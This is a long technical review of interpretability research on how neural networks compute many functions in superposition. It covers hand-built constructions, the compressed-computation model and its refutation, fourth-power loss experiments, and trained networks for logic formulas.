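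The failure seems to begin in the on-indicators of inactive networks. If an active network shares a neuron with an inactive one, it disturbs one of the six copies of each of the inactive network's neurons, and the inactive network's on-indicator reads 1/6. The next layer removes this error because it is below 0.25. But if two active networks disturb different copies, the indicator reads 1/3, which is too large to remove. With two networks active, this should happen to about eight of the 555 inactive networks in the first layer alone.

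An inactive network that is partly on activates neurons that should be silent. Those neurons let through more noise, which can switch on more networks. The researchers call this a "seizure", a term borrowed from a commenter. The error eventually reaches even the on-indicators of active networks, which in theory should have none.

The worst-case errors may be larger than those in the table. For one active network, the researchers tested each of the 557 networks in turn, but for two or three they sampled 55,700 random combinations. The largest errors were still changing slightly as they added samples.

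### How wide the large network has to be

In a comment under the post, one of the researchers wrote that the framework works when T(w/d)² is below about 0.004. In the main test, this quantity is 557 × (4/1,000)², or 0.0089, more than twice the limit. For the same widths, the limit allows about 250 small networks. That many would fit without sharing any neurons, so superposition gains nothing at this size within the range where the framework works.

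In general, the small networks need to share neurons only if Tw exceeds d. Then T is greater than d/w, so T(w/d)² is greater than w/d. Both conditions can hold only if w/d is below 0.004, so the large network must be more than 250 times as wide as each small one.

Beyond that point the gain increases in proportion to the ratio of the widths. A large network 2,500 times as wide as each small one could run ten times as many small networks as would fit without sharing. A network as wide as GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons per layer, could run about 2,360 small networks of width 4, compared with 768 without sharing.

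The theoretical limit for one active network, T = d²/w², corresponds to T(w/d)² = 1, so the practical limit of 0.004 is 250 times stricter. At the practical limit, the small networks together have 0.4% as many weights as the large one. The 0.004 figure is rough and comes from tests of one kind of small network. Wider networks have room for more copies of each neuron, which makes each accidental overlap less harmful. The researcher expects that large enough networks can avoid false activations.

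The researchers think adding layers that correct errors could keep the small networks working for longer. But correcting the rotated points as well as the on-indicators would require them to allow only certain angles.

The difficulty of fitting in many small networks raises the question of how language models memorise so many facts. The researchers speculate that many of the computations are not independent. For example, looking up the location of the Eiffel Tower and looking up the capital of France both return "Paris", so the two lookups can use the same neurons without keeping their outputs separate. One of the researchers adds that very early results from splitting the weights of models such as GPT-2 small into simple components rarely showed more components than neurons in a layer. If later work confirms this, these models are far from the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight.

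### Alternating between two blocks

In the comments on the rotations experiment, Gibson identified false activation as the main problem and suggested that the large network determine early which small networks are active. The researchers replied that this would work in their test, where the same small networks stay active throughout. They wanted a more general method because in a real network, the circuits used in later layers probably depend on the results of earlier ones.

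In Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition*, exactly one small network is active, and the input specifies which one. The large network's d neurons form d/w memory blocks of w neurons each, and every small network has its own ordered pair of blocks.

Suppose a small network uses blocks 3 and 7. Its input starts in block 3, and the weights from block 3 to block 7 are the weights of its first layer. Block 3 also has weights to all the other blocks, but those belong to other small networks and would produce unwanted values. The input therefore includes a code for block 7, which adds a large negative bias to every other block so that their ReLUs output 0. A code for block 3 supplies the small network's biases. Block 7 then contains exactly the output of the small network's first layer.

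The next layer sends the result from block 7 back to block 3, this time silencing every block except block 3. The data keep moving between the two blocks until the small network has finished. The name comes from ping-pong buffers, a programming technique that alternates between two areas of memory. An extra layer at the start moves the input into its block, and another at the end moves the output to a fixed position.

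Using pairs of blocks is what gives the design its capacity. If each small network stayed in one block, only d/w of them would fit. With d/w choices for each member of the pair, the number is

T = (d/w)² = d²/w².

Each w × w piece of the large weight matrix belongs to exactly one small network. The small networks share neurons but not weights, so they cannot interfere as long as only one is active. For d = 1,000 and w = 10, the design runs 10,000 small networks without error. The earlier construction has the same theoretical limit, but its errors at that limit are as large as the signal.

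### The cost of the codes

The simplest code for a block is one-hot, which gives each block its own neuron and sets only the chosen block's neuron to 1. Two such codes add 2d/w neurons to the layer. Gibson saves almost half of these by writing one code in binary, which takes only log₂(d/w) neurons, rounded up.

A binary code is enough to silence blocks. Each block can receive a large negative bias for every bit that differs from its own number, so only the block with the matching number receives none. The code that supplies the small network's biases cannot be this short, because those biases can be arbitrary and a weighted sum of a few bits cannot produce an arbitrary set of values for every block. The two blocks swap roles at each layer, so their codes must also switch between one-hot and binary.

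Gibson tested 16,384 randomly initialised small networks of width 8. The large network had 128 blocks, with 1,024 neurons for the data and 256 for the codes. Giving every small network its own neurons would have required a width of 131,072. The binary code, which Gibson thought of after the test, would reduce the total width from 1,280 to 1,159.

The test covered only one layer of computation, but each layer's output is exact and has the same format as its input, so later layers work in the same way. A one-layer test would be weak evidence for a noisy construction. The test did not check the binary code.

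With the binary code, the small networks' weights and biases would amount to about 88% of the large network's parameters in each layer that computes. The loading and unloading layers add to the overhead. Most of their parameters have no use because the input always arrives in the same place and the output always leaves from the same place. Gibson tentatively thinks this overhead is not just a peculiarity of this design.

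The design works only when a single network is active. If two were active, each one's code would silence the other's block. Even if the codes left both blocks on, each network's data would reach the other's block through weights that belong to a third network. Gibson has been looking for a version that handles z active networks with only about z times as many parameters.

It also does not meet the epsilon-linear standard of Hänni and colleagues. All the small networks that end in block 7 leave their outputs in the same eight neurons, so a linear read-off for an inactive network would pick up the output of whichever network had just run, when it should return 0. A later layer can use the codes to tell the outputs apart, but this takes another nonlinear step. The small networks use the neurons in turn, and results from different networks are never present at the same time.

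### Should a construction tolerate noise?

Gibson is sceptical of any construction that allows noise in its intermediate layers because of the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a small change in its input. Formulas for very large networks leave out such factors, even though these can determine whether a construction works at any realistic size. Gibson prefers designs that give exactly the right answer with a known probability and fail completely the rest of the time, because concrete numbers are easier to obtain for them.

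The rotations experiment supports the concern about hidden factors. Rotations do not magnify errors, yet the theoretical limit was still 250 times too generous. But Gibson's design avoids noise partly because the input includes a clean code for the active network. A network that had to work out which network was active from features in superposition would face interference before it could choose a block. One of the researchers behind the rotations experiment expects every step of computation in superposition to add some noise.

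Training can also produce designs that are usually exact. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* describes a trained toy network that assigns each token a binary hash, a pattern of two values. The network seems to approximate a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that sometimes indicates that an item is present when it isn't, and it outputs the correct set of tokens with high probability. The researchers cannot yet fully explain how it works.

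An objection to how such designs are compared came up in the discussion under *Ping pong computation in superposition*. *Circuits in Superposition 2* lets the designer choose a separate linear map to place each small network's input in the large network. When only one small network is active, that map could also write a binary code for that network's weights, which would be readable as long as the sum of the inputs stays away from 0. The large network would then need only general machinery for running any small network from its code, so it could handle any number of them without storing their weights. The commenter who described this trick called it silly, because a real network would have to store that information somewhere.

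The proposed remedy is a fixed input format in which one part holds the small network's input and the other holds a binary code of about log₂T bits. For T = 16,384 small networks, that is 14 bits, enough to identify a network but far too few to describe its weights. Gibson's design already nearly follows this rule, since its codes only identify blocks and the weights stay in the large network. Another participant accepted the objection and suggested considering only small networks so deep, compared with the large network's width, that the activations can't hold a full description of the small networks' weights. The participant called this "a hacky fix".

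## The network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons

Hand-coded networks show what a layer with shared neurons could do, but not whether training would find such weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network that appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Its error was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the functions exactly and ignores the rest. Five months later, another group traced the lower error to an unintended term in the training target. In July 2026, a modified version of the experiment produced a network that probably does compute all 100 functions. Stefan Heimersheim worked on all three projects.

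### The original model

The network receives 100 features, each of which is zero 99% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. For each feature x, it should output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection adds the input to the neurons' output, so the neurons only have to compute ReLU(x).

Braun and colleagues built the network to test parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. To make the test more realistic, they gave each feature a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space instead of its own coordinate. The neurons read from this space and write back to it, and the network reads each output along the corresponding input's direction.

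The naive solution gives 50 features a neuron each and has the neurons output nothing for the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, the error is ReLU(x). This is 0 whenever x is negative, so the average squared error is

½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6.

Half the features have this error and half have none, so the average error is 1/12, or 0.0833, per active feature. Jai Bhagat and colleagues re-examined the trained network in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* and report that it reached about 0.06.

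The weights also suggested that features shared neurons. For each neuron and feature, Braun and colleagues multiplied how strongly the neuron reads the feature by how strongly it writes to that feature's output. Several neurons contributed to each feature's output, and the network treated all 100 features about equally. When a single feature had the value 1, its output was about 1.6 instead of 2. They attributed this shortfall to the squared error, because larger output weights would correct this output but increase the total error.

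Computation in superposition should depend on sparse inputs, but the researchers suspected that their network depended on sparsity too little. Their experiments could not settle whether it was computing in superposition, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation" instead.

### An unintended term in the target

Because the random directions overlap slightly, reading the copy of the input along one feature's direction gives that feature's value plus about 3% of every other active feature, with a random sign. The loss compares the final output with x + ReLU(x), so the neurons have to cancel these extra amounts as well as compute the ReLUs. Their real target is

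ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a 100 × 100 mixing matrix. Its diagonal is zero, and its other entries are the overlaps with their signs reversed.

Braun and colleagues chose 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the naive solution at that size, while smaller spaces caused more interference and worse performance. They also found that most of the noise in the outputs of inactive features came from the neurons, so the embedding looked like a minor source of error.

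The extra term can reduce the error from sharing a neuron, even though one would expect it to make the task harder. Suppose one neuron has to serve two features, only one of which is active at a time, with value 1. If the neuron serves only the first feature, the squared error is 0 when that feature is active and 1 when the other is, an average of 0.5. If it serves both, with an output weight of 1/2 to each, both outputs are 1/2 whichever feature is active. One should be 1 and the other 0, so the squared error is 1/4 + 1/4, again 0.5.

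Now suppose the mixing matrix adds 0.2 of each feature to the other's target. The correct outputs are 1 and 0.2 when the first feature is active, and 0.2 and 1 when the second is. A shared neuron with output weights of 0.6 is off by 0.4 on both outputs, for a squared error of 0.32. A neuron that responds only to the first feature can produce 1 and 0.2 exactly, but it outputs nothing for the second feature, so its squared error averages 0.52 over the two. Sharing a neuron always makes one feature leak into the other's output, but it gives the lower error here because the targets include some of that leak.

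If the mixing were −0.2, the shared neuron would have an error of 0.72 and sharing would be worse. A network with 100 features has many possible combinations, and training can favour the ones where the mixing helps.

### What happens when the mixing is removed

Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing caused the gain. They dropped the residual connection and the embedding, and trained 50 neurons directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, which let them choose M. When M had the values that the original embedding produces, the simpler network behaved like the original. A random symmetric M gave almost exactly the same losses, and a random M without symmetry gave a similar pattern. With M = 0, the networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat the naive solution.

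They also varied the typical size of the entries of M from 0 to 0.08, training a new network for each value. As the entries grew, the loss first fell almost linearly, then rose. It was lowest near 0.03, which happens to be the typical size for an embedding in 1,000 dimensions.

The original claim could still hold if mixing only helped training find a good solution that also worked on clean labels. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing, then continued its training on clean labels (M = 0). The loss rose to the naive value or higher as soon as the labels changed.

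For inputs with one active feature, linear algebra leads to the same conclusion without any training. Setting each feature to 1 in turn gives 100 lists of outputs, which form the columns of a 100 × 100 matrix. On clean labels, this should be the identity matrix. But every column is a weighted sum of the same 50 vectors, one for each neuron's output weights, so the matrix has a rank of at most 50. Its total squared distance from the identity is therefore at least 50, or 1/2 per feature, and the naive solution achieves this minimum. Averaging over the possible values of x multiplies 1/2 by 1/6, which gives 0.0833.

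The naive loss is therefore the lowest that 50 neurons can reach on such inputs, however the computation is distributed among them. The argument does not cover inputs with more than one active feature, which make up about a quarter of the inputs when each feature is active 1% of the time. However, Bhagat and colleagues report that networks trained on inputs with exactly one active feature behave very similarly to networks trained with each feature active 1% of the time or less.

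The same calculation shows the mixing is large enough to account for the whole gain. For an embedding in 1,000 dimensions, mixing lowers the minimum error on positive inputs from 0.083 to about 0.048. If the neurons output nothing for negative inputs, the uncorrected mixing adds about 0.017, for a total of 0.065. The trained network's error of 0.06 lies between these two values. The calculation also gives an average output of 1.63 for an active feature with value 1, close to the 1.6 that Braun and colleagues measured.

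### The directions that the neurons keep

An eigenvector of M is a combination of features that M multiplies by a single number, its eigenvalue. When the active features are positive, the target is x + Mx, so combinations with positive eigenvalues are larger in the target than in the input, and ignoring them causes more error. The 50 neurons can preserve only 50 of the 100 independent directions, and the best ones to keep are those with the largest eigenvalues. About half the eigenvalues are positive, so these are roughly the directions with positive eigenvalues.

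The trained weights follow this pattern. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' read and write directions lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. They also multiplied the input and output weights together, leaving out the ReLU. The product preserved only about 50 directions well, the ones that the target enlarges most, and its entries were strongly correlated with those of M.

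To check whether M alone could produce the gain, Bhagat and colleagues built a network from it without training. The trained input weights were almost all positive or zero, so they used semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a matrix by the product of two smaller ones, only one of which may contain negative numbers. They applied it to M plus the identity and used the factor without negative numbers as the input weights. The resulting network beat the naive solution, but its loss was higher than the trained network's and it worked over a narrower range of mixing sizes. Its weights were also less sparse and lacked the trained weights' relationship to M. Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully reverse-engineered the trained network.

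When features are active more than about 20% of the time, trained networks give half the features a neuron each and nearly ignore the rest. They still beat the naive solution, even on clean labels, because they approximate a bias term. Each ignored output receives small positive weights from many neurons, and when many features are active, these contributions add up to a fairly steady value. For a feature that is always active, ReLU(x) averages 1/4, so a constant output of 1/4 instead of 0 would reduce the squared error from 0.167 to 0.104. Bhagat and colleagues built another network by hand, adding such an offset to the naive solution, and it matched or beat the trained networks. When features were active 10% of the time or less, no offset improved the squared error.

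The two solutions also resolve Braun and colleagues' doubt about sparsity. They had tested each network only at the sparsity used in its training. Bhagat and colleagues tested each network at many levels and found that those trained on sparse inputs did worse on dense ones, while those trained on dense inputs had no advantage on sparse ones. The original network does depend on sparsity, but its gain comes from the mixing.

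### Training on the fourth power of the error

A researcher commenting on the refutation argued that squared error is a poor match for computation in superposition, which produces many low-precision results and mainly has to limit the worst noise. They suggested using more discrete labels, a loss that penalizes large errors more, or a task in which later steps use many imprecise intermediate results.

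Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead of the average squared error. The network has 50 ReLU neurons without biases, which read 100 features directly. Each feature is active 2% of the time, so an input has two active features on average. There is no residual connection, so M is zero and the target is exactly ReLU(x). As a control, they trained the same network on the squared error and again got the naive solution.

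The neuron with two features shows why the exponent in the loss matters. If it computes only one feature, the error is 0 for one input and 1 for the other, so the average loss is 1/2 with either exponent. If it is shared between both features, each input produces two errors of 1/2. The squares of these errors add up to 1/2, the same loss as before, but their fourth powers add up to 1/8, a quarter of that loss.

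A larger network can also spread the leak over many outputs. Suppose that 50 neurons serve 100 features equally, and that a feature with value 1 produces the value a in its own output. The limit on the rank means that the squares of the 99 unwanted outputs must add up to at least a² on average. The squared error is therefore at least

(1 − a)² + a²,

which is smallest at a = 1/2, where it equals the naive solution's 0.5. If the leak is the same size in all 99 outputs, the sum of the fourth powers is

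(1 − a)⁴ + a⁴/99.

This reaches its minimum of 0.0056 at a = 0.82, about 90 times lower than the naive solution's 0.5. The estimate assumes perfectly even leaks and a single active feature, so a real network should gain less.

The naive solution's loss was about 28 times the trained network's. Adding an offset to the naive solution reduced its loss by only about 7%, to 26 times the trained network's. A network with random weights had 56 times the trained network's loss. The fourth powers in the loss exaggerate these differences, since errors 2.3 times as large multiply it by 28. Even so, the offset's effect is far too small to explain the gap, and no mixing term is present to explain it either.

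The errors were also spread almost evenly over the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the 100 features' squared errors by their mean. If half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors, the result is 1. The network trained on squared error scored 0.999, while the one trained on the fourth power of the error scored 0.031. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave values between 0.028 and 0.046, and the results barely changed with the random starting weights. All the tested exponents above two therefore lead to sharing.

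### How the trained network shares its neurons

The 5,000 input weights fall into two groups. Most are negative, about −0.02, and the rest are positive, about 0.34. A feature's codeword is the set of neurons to which it has a large positive weight. Each codeword has five to seven neurons, 5.5 on average, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

When only one feature is active and its value is 1, each neuron in its codeword outputs about 0.34, while the small negative weights keep the other neurons at 0. The output weights turn this pattern into about 0.81 for the active feature, plus small errors in the other outputs. If the feature's value is −1, the neurons in its codeword output 0 and each of the others outputs about 0.02, so the result stays close to the correct value of 0.

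Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim confirmed with a swap test that the choice of neurons identifies the feature. For every pair of features with codewords of the same length, they took the values that one feature produces in its codeword and placed them on the neurons of the other feature's codeword. In every case, the largest output was for the feature whose neurons received the values.

The output weights mostly undo the input weights, but not exactly, because 50 neurons cannot preserve 100 independent values. The closest linear substitute for an exact inverse is a matrix called the pseudoinverse. The trained output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.996 with it, where 1 would mean identical up to scale. Since codewords overlap little, each feature's output relies mainly on the neurons that encode that feature. A scaled pseudoinverse also suits the loss because, if it treats all features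 equally, it gives the smallest total squared leak possible at its rank for a given strength of the correct outputs.

Every feature's output falls short of the correct value by almost the same fraction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute the shortfall to interference, because a stronger output for the active feature would also leak more into the many inactive ones. The measured slope of 0.81 is close to the 0.82 that minimises the loss in the idealised calculation.

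Given the list of codewords, three numbers describe most of the network: the input weight inside a codeword, the input weight outside it, and the scale of the pseudoinverse. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built a network from these three numbers and the trained codewords, and its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. They then replaced the trained codewords with designed ones. The table compares the results. "Balanced" means that all codewords have the same length and all neurons belong to the same number of codewords.

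| Input weights | Output weights | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 1.00 |
| Trained | Pseudoinverse, substituted after training | 1.15 |
| Trained with the pseudoinverse in place | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained codewords, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, two values | Trained | 1.06 |
| Trained codewords, separate value for every weight | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
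| Balanced codewords with reduced overlap, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Random codewords with reduced overlap, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Balanced codewords, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Random codewords, two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.90 |

Each designed codeword in the table has five neurons. To reduce overlap between codewords, the researchers repeatedly picked two feature-neuron connections and swapped their neurons, keeping each swap unless it increased the sum of squared overlaps. This matters because the fourth power penalises the largest overlaps most.

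Codewords of five neurons gave the lowest loss of any length tested, possibly because longer codewords would have to overlap more. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs, and 100 codewords of five neurons contain 1,000 pairs, so there may be room for all codewords to share at most one neuron with each other. 100 codewords of six neurons would contain 1,500 pairs, so some would have to share at least two neurons.

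### What remains unexplained

No designed network matched the trained one. Part of the remaining gap comes from the exact input weights, which vary within codewords. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, as one would expect if training reduces the load on them. This accounts for about 67% of the variation. But load cannot be the only cause, because when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted separate weights to a balanced code, in which every neuron has the same load, the weights varied almost as much as in the trained network.

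The output weights also differ slightly from the pseudoinverse, and nobody has explained why. Training can largely compensate for the difference, since a network trained with the pseudoinverse in place has a loss only 5% higher. There is also no sign that the codewords training found are special, since a designed set does slightly better in the three-number description. Almost the same details remain unexplained in Gibson's network for detecting active features, which also learned a binary code.

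Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say their network appears to use the random sparse codewords that Hänni and colleagues proposed, but they call the match suggestive rather than exact. Hänni and colleagues' theory concerns ANDs of Boolean features, while this network applies a ReLU to each continuous feature separately. It does not combine features with one another, and neither does the absolute value network of Elhage and colleagues.

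Each feature uses only about a ninth of the neurons, although the inputs contain no noise. In the preliminary experiment with small circuits, noise led training to use few neurons per circuit, so something other than noise can also have this effect. That experiment minimised squared error, so the change of loss is a likely reason this network uses few neurons per feature without noise.

In the main version, each input feature has its own coordinate, so the features are not in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also restored the random embedding in 1,000 dimensions, without the residual connection, and found the same solution. But 100 features can fit in 1,000 dimensions without superposition, so this version does not test whether the network can compute on inputs in superposition either.

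In two smaller experiments, the researchers embedded the features in half as many dimensions. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, the errors remained fairly even, with a spread of 0.20 instead of 0.03. With 1,000 features, 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, the spread was 0.06. The researchers measured only how evenly the errors were distributed and did not check for codewords, so they describe these results as indications rather than confirmation. All the networks they report have exactly twice as many features as neurons, so it is unclear how far the ratio can rise before sharing neurons stops being worthwhile. They also do not know whether the solution still works in networks with several layers, or whether such networks would learn to correct errors.

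### Why the loss matters

When one feature is active, the network trained on the fourth power of the error has a larger squared error than the naive solution. If that feature has the value 1, its output is about 0.81, so the squares of the unwanted outputs must add up to at least 0.66 on average. Adding the squared shortfall in the correct output brings the total to at least 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the naive solution. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report squared errors far below the naive solution's, but they measure each feature's error only on inputs where that feature is positive. This leaves out the unwanted outputs for inactive features, which make up most of the total.

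The network has therefore replaced a few large errors with many small ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how later layers use the outputs. A layer with a threshold, like the error-correcting layers of Hänni and colleagues, can remove small leaks but cannot recover a feature that the network has left out. For such a layer, the fourth power of the error is a better measure than the square. The epsilon-linear standard goes further in the same direction, because it limits only the largest error, however many small ones there are. If a later layer instead adds many outputs without a threshold, the small leaks can accumulate, and the change may not be an improvement.

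The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues developed superposition despite being trained on squared error, because their output ReLUs remove some of the interference before the loss is computed. In the compressed computation model, the outputs are weighted sums of the neurons, so all interference adds to the loss. According to another comment on the refutation, squared error in a linear read-out depends only on the average squared overlap between feature directions. A few pairs of features with identical directions can therefore add as much to the loss as slight overlaps among all the features, even though a later layer could separate the features only in the second case.

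Language model training penalises errors in the predicted probabilities of the next word, rather than applying either of these losses to hidden features. How much an error in a hidden feature increases the training loss therefore depends on what later layers do with it. The plateaus that Heimersheim and Mendel found in GPT-2 small suggest that small errors may have little effect on the loss there. If large errors in individual features also increase the loss substantially, training would favour sharing neurons, much as it did under the fourth power. Measuring how a language model's loss changes with the size of an error in a single feature would test this more directly than choosing an exponent for a toy network.

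## What networks learn when trained on logic and detection tasks

The network trained on the fourth power of the error handles each feature separately, so it does not show whether training can also find shared neurons for logic. Adam Newgas tested this in *Compressed Computation* by training layers on universal AND. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks to evaluate logical formulas. In 2026, Gibson trained a network to detect which of many tokens were present. In all three studies, the trained networks used several neurons to compute each result, as the theoretical designs do, but their weights differed from those designs in several ways.

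### Training on universal AND

In Newgas's main experiment, a network with a layer of 1,000 neurons receives 100 features, exactly three of which are active, and has to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs. Each feature has its own input and each AND has its own output, so only the computation between them is in superposition. A second trained matrix computes each AND as a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. This matrix can have about five million weights because the experiment limits the number of neurons, not the number of parameters.

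On any input, three pairs have both members active, 291 have one, and the other 4,656 have none. A network that always output 0 would be right for 99.94% of pairs. Newgas therefore weighted the errors so that the three cases counted equally. Training also included weight decay, which penalises large weights.

After training, each neuron's input weights took only two values. In a representative neuron, about 75% of the features have a weight of 0.1 and the rest have −0.25, with no visible pattern in which features get which weight. Neither weight is near zero, so every neuron responds to every feature. The same solution appeared at almost every width, with larger errors in narrower layers. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough to compute each AND in its own neuron without error, the network still shared neurons among ANDs.

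To see how the read-out works, we can sort the neurons into four groups by their weights for features 1 and 2. The table gives each group's output when no other feature is active and the bias is 0.05.

| Group | Weights for features 1 and 2 | Share of neurons | Neither active | Only 1 active | Only 2 active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
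| B | 0.1 and −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 and 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| D | −0.25 and −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A − B − C + D) | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Newgas gives group D the same share as groups B and C, but the shares would then add up to more than 100%. The trained read-off weights closely match the combination in the last row. Other active features add noise to every neuron, and averaging over each group reduces this noise.

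Newgas contrasts this circuit with the theoretical constructions, and it does differ from the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues. But its read-out is essentially the same as in their random-weight layers, with groups A and D as the same-sign neurons and groups B and C as the opposite-sign ones. When Newgas froze the input weights at random values and trained only the read-out, the read-out weights followed a similar pattern, and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. Training the input weights therefore improved a solution already available in a random layer. Newgas doubts that the two-valued weights would appear outside toy models.

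Other read-off weights produce other functions from the same neurons. In the example, feature 1 is 4A + (8/3)B − 4C − (8/3)D, and the XOR of the two features is (20/3)(B + C − 2D). (Newgas's formula for feature 1 mistakenly swaps groups B and C.) If feature 2 never occurs in a probe's training data, feature 1 and the XOR are identical on those data, so the probe might learn the XOR and fail once feature 2 appears. This is a known worry about probes, but Newgas points out that the XOR needs larger read-off weights, so penalising large weights should favour feature 1.

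### When dense connections beat sparse ones

In the sparse construction, each neuron reads few features and picks up little noise, but only a few neurons are available for each pair. In the dense solution, every neuron is noisy, but the read-out can average over all of them. With s active features out of m and d neurons, Newgas estimates the variance of a reading, ignoring constant factors, as:

- s²/d for the dense solution
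- s/(√d log²m) for the sparse construction.

The dense solution should therefore be better when s is below about √d/log²m. For 10,000 features and a million neurons, this limit is about 12 active features, using natural logarithms.

For the main experiment, however, the same formula gives a limit of 1.5, below the three features that were active, so it does not explain why training found the dense solution there. The sparse construction would not be sparse at this size, because its formula for the probability of a connection, log²m/√d, gives 67%.

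The estimate also leaves out an advantage of the dense solution, which is that its read-out errors cancel on average whenever the AND is false. In the sparse construction, other active features always push a reading upwards, and the variance does not include this average error.

We can compare the two designs directly at the experiment's size. For the dense layer, take the weights and bias from the table above, and scale the reading to average 1 when both features are active. For the sparse layer, connect each neuron to each feature with probability 0.08, which is close to the best choice, so that a pair shares 6.4 neurons on average. The typical (root-mean-square) errors are then roughly:

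| Active members of the pair | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| One | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.13 |

With the three cases weighted equally, as in training, the overall error is about 0.07 for the dense layer and 0.15 for the sparse one. If every pair counted equally instead, the many inactive pairs would dominate the average, and the sparse layer would have about half the dense layer's squared error, though always outputting 0 would beat both. Newgas's weighting may therefore have favored the dense solution.

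Weight decay also favors spreading a computation across many neurons. If a read-out averages n neurons, each with weight 1/n, the squared weights sum to 1/n, so the penalty falls as n grows. This may explain why the network did not use dedicated neurons even when it had enough of them.

Training did not switch to the sparse construction as the number of active features grew. With ten or more, it began to find worse solutions, especially when the layer had no more neurons than features. Some networks output about 0.4 for each active member of a pair, so their output for an AND was 0, 0.4 or 0.8 when zero, one or two of its inputs were active. If these three cases count equally, 0.4 is the best coefficient for a sum of two features without a constant, so these networks were only adding their inputs and computed no logic. Others left the input weights near their random starting values and relied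 on the read-out.

Newgas did not test the full range of sparsities or explain why training produced these particular weights, and the error estimates rely on unproven approximations.

### Reading a formula from the signs of the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit asked whether gradient descent, the usual training method, finds codewords like those in Adler and Shavit's construction. They call the general idea feature channel coding. The inputs to a calculation share a set of neurons, called a channel, and every neuron in the channel performs that same calculation. Channels overlap, but two inputs from different channels share fewer neurons than two inputs from the same channel.

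The first example is a network with 16 true-or-false input variables, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The network must compute a formula that divides the variables into eight pairs and is true if both variables in at least one pair are true. The training set had 30,000 examples, each with two to six true variables, and the formula was true for about half of them.

The trained weights look disordered until we separate the neurons by the sign of their output weight. Among neurons with a positive output weight, the two variables in each pair have almost identical input weights. Variables 3 and 11, for instance, both have positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. These neurons have negative biases, so each computes a soft version of AND,

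ReLU(x3 + x11 − b),

where b is a learned number instead of exactly 1, and the weights are only roughly equal.

When variables 3 and 11 are both true, they reinforce each other in all six neurons. Variables 3 and 4 belong to different pairs and share only neurons 0 and 4, so together they produce a weaker signal. Neuron 4 alone would be an unreliable indicator, because four of the eight pairs share it.

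Neurons with a negative output weight provide evidence against the formula. In these neurons, the two variables in a pair usually have weights of opposite sign. The weights cancel if both variables are true, but a variable with a positive weight activates the neuron if its partner is false. When variables 3 and 4 are true without their partners, both activate neuron 3, whose strong negative output offsets the incorrect positive signal from neurons 0 and 4.

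This makes it possible to recover the formula from the input weights alone, without running the network. Adler and colleagues drop the signs of the weights and pair each variable with the one whose weights correlate most closely with its own. Dropping the signs helps because partners have equal signs in one group of neurons and opposite signs in the other. They tested ten random formulas for each combination of network size and amount of training data. When a network had enough data to learn its formula well, the method almost always recovered every pair. The method relies on knowing that the formula consists of pairs.

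This example is evidence for shared codes but not for computation in superposition, because the network had 16 neurons for eight ANDs, enough for each AND to have its own. Adler and colleagues suggest, without proof, that training produces overlapping codes because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones. The task is also easier than universal AND, because the single output only has to indicate that some pair is present, not which one.

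### What happens as the formula grows

To find the limits of these codes, Adler and colleagues trained networks on formulas made of clauses, each an AND of four variables. The networks had 32 variables and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and the formulas had between 2 and 64 clauses. False examples were hard to recognise because each contained three of the four variables from some clause, along with unrelated variables.

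For each clause, the researchers counted the neurons that had a positive output weight and positive weights for all four of the clause's variables. These neurons form the clause's code. With 64 neurons and four clauses, each code had about 14 neurons. As the number of clauses grew, the codes shrank. Training errors began when the average code fell below about 1.5 to 2 neurons, which happened when there were about as many clauses as neurons.

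A simple count gives roughly this limit. A network with 32 neurons and 32 variables has 1,024 input weights. About half the neurons have a positive output weight, and about half of their input weights are positive, which leaves about 256 positive weights for codes. Each neuron in a clause's code uses four of these weights for that clause, so there is room for about 64 neuron-clause pairs, or two neurons for each of 32 clauses. The trained networks reached about this number.

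However, the count is not a strict ceiling, because it doesn't account for shared variables, which let one positive weight serve several clauses. If the signs were random, each of the 16 neurons with a positive output weight would match a given clause with probability 1/16, so every clause would have one such neuron on average, regardless of the number of clauses. The count falls below one for more than 64 clauses, so it cannot be an upper bound there.

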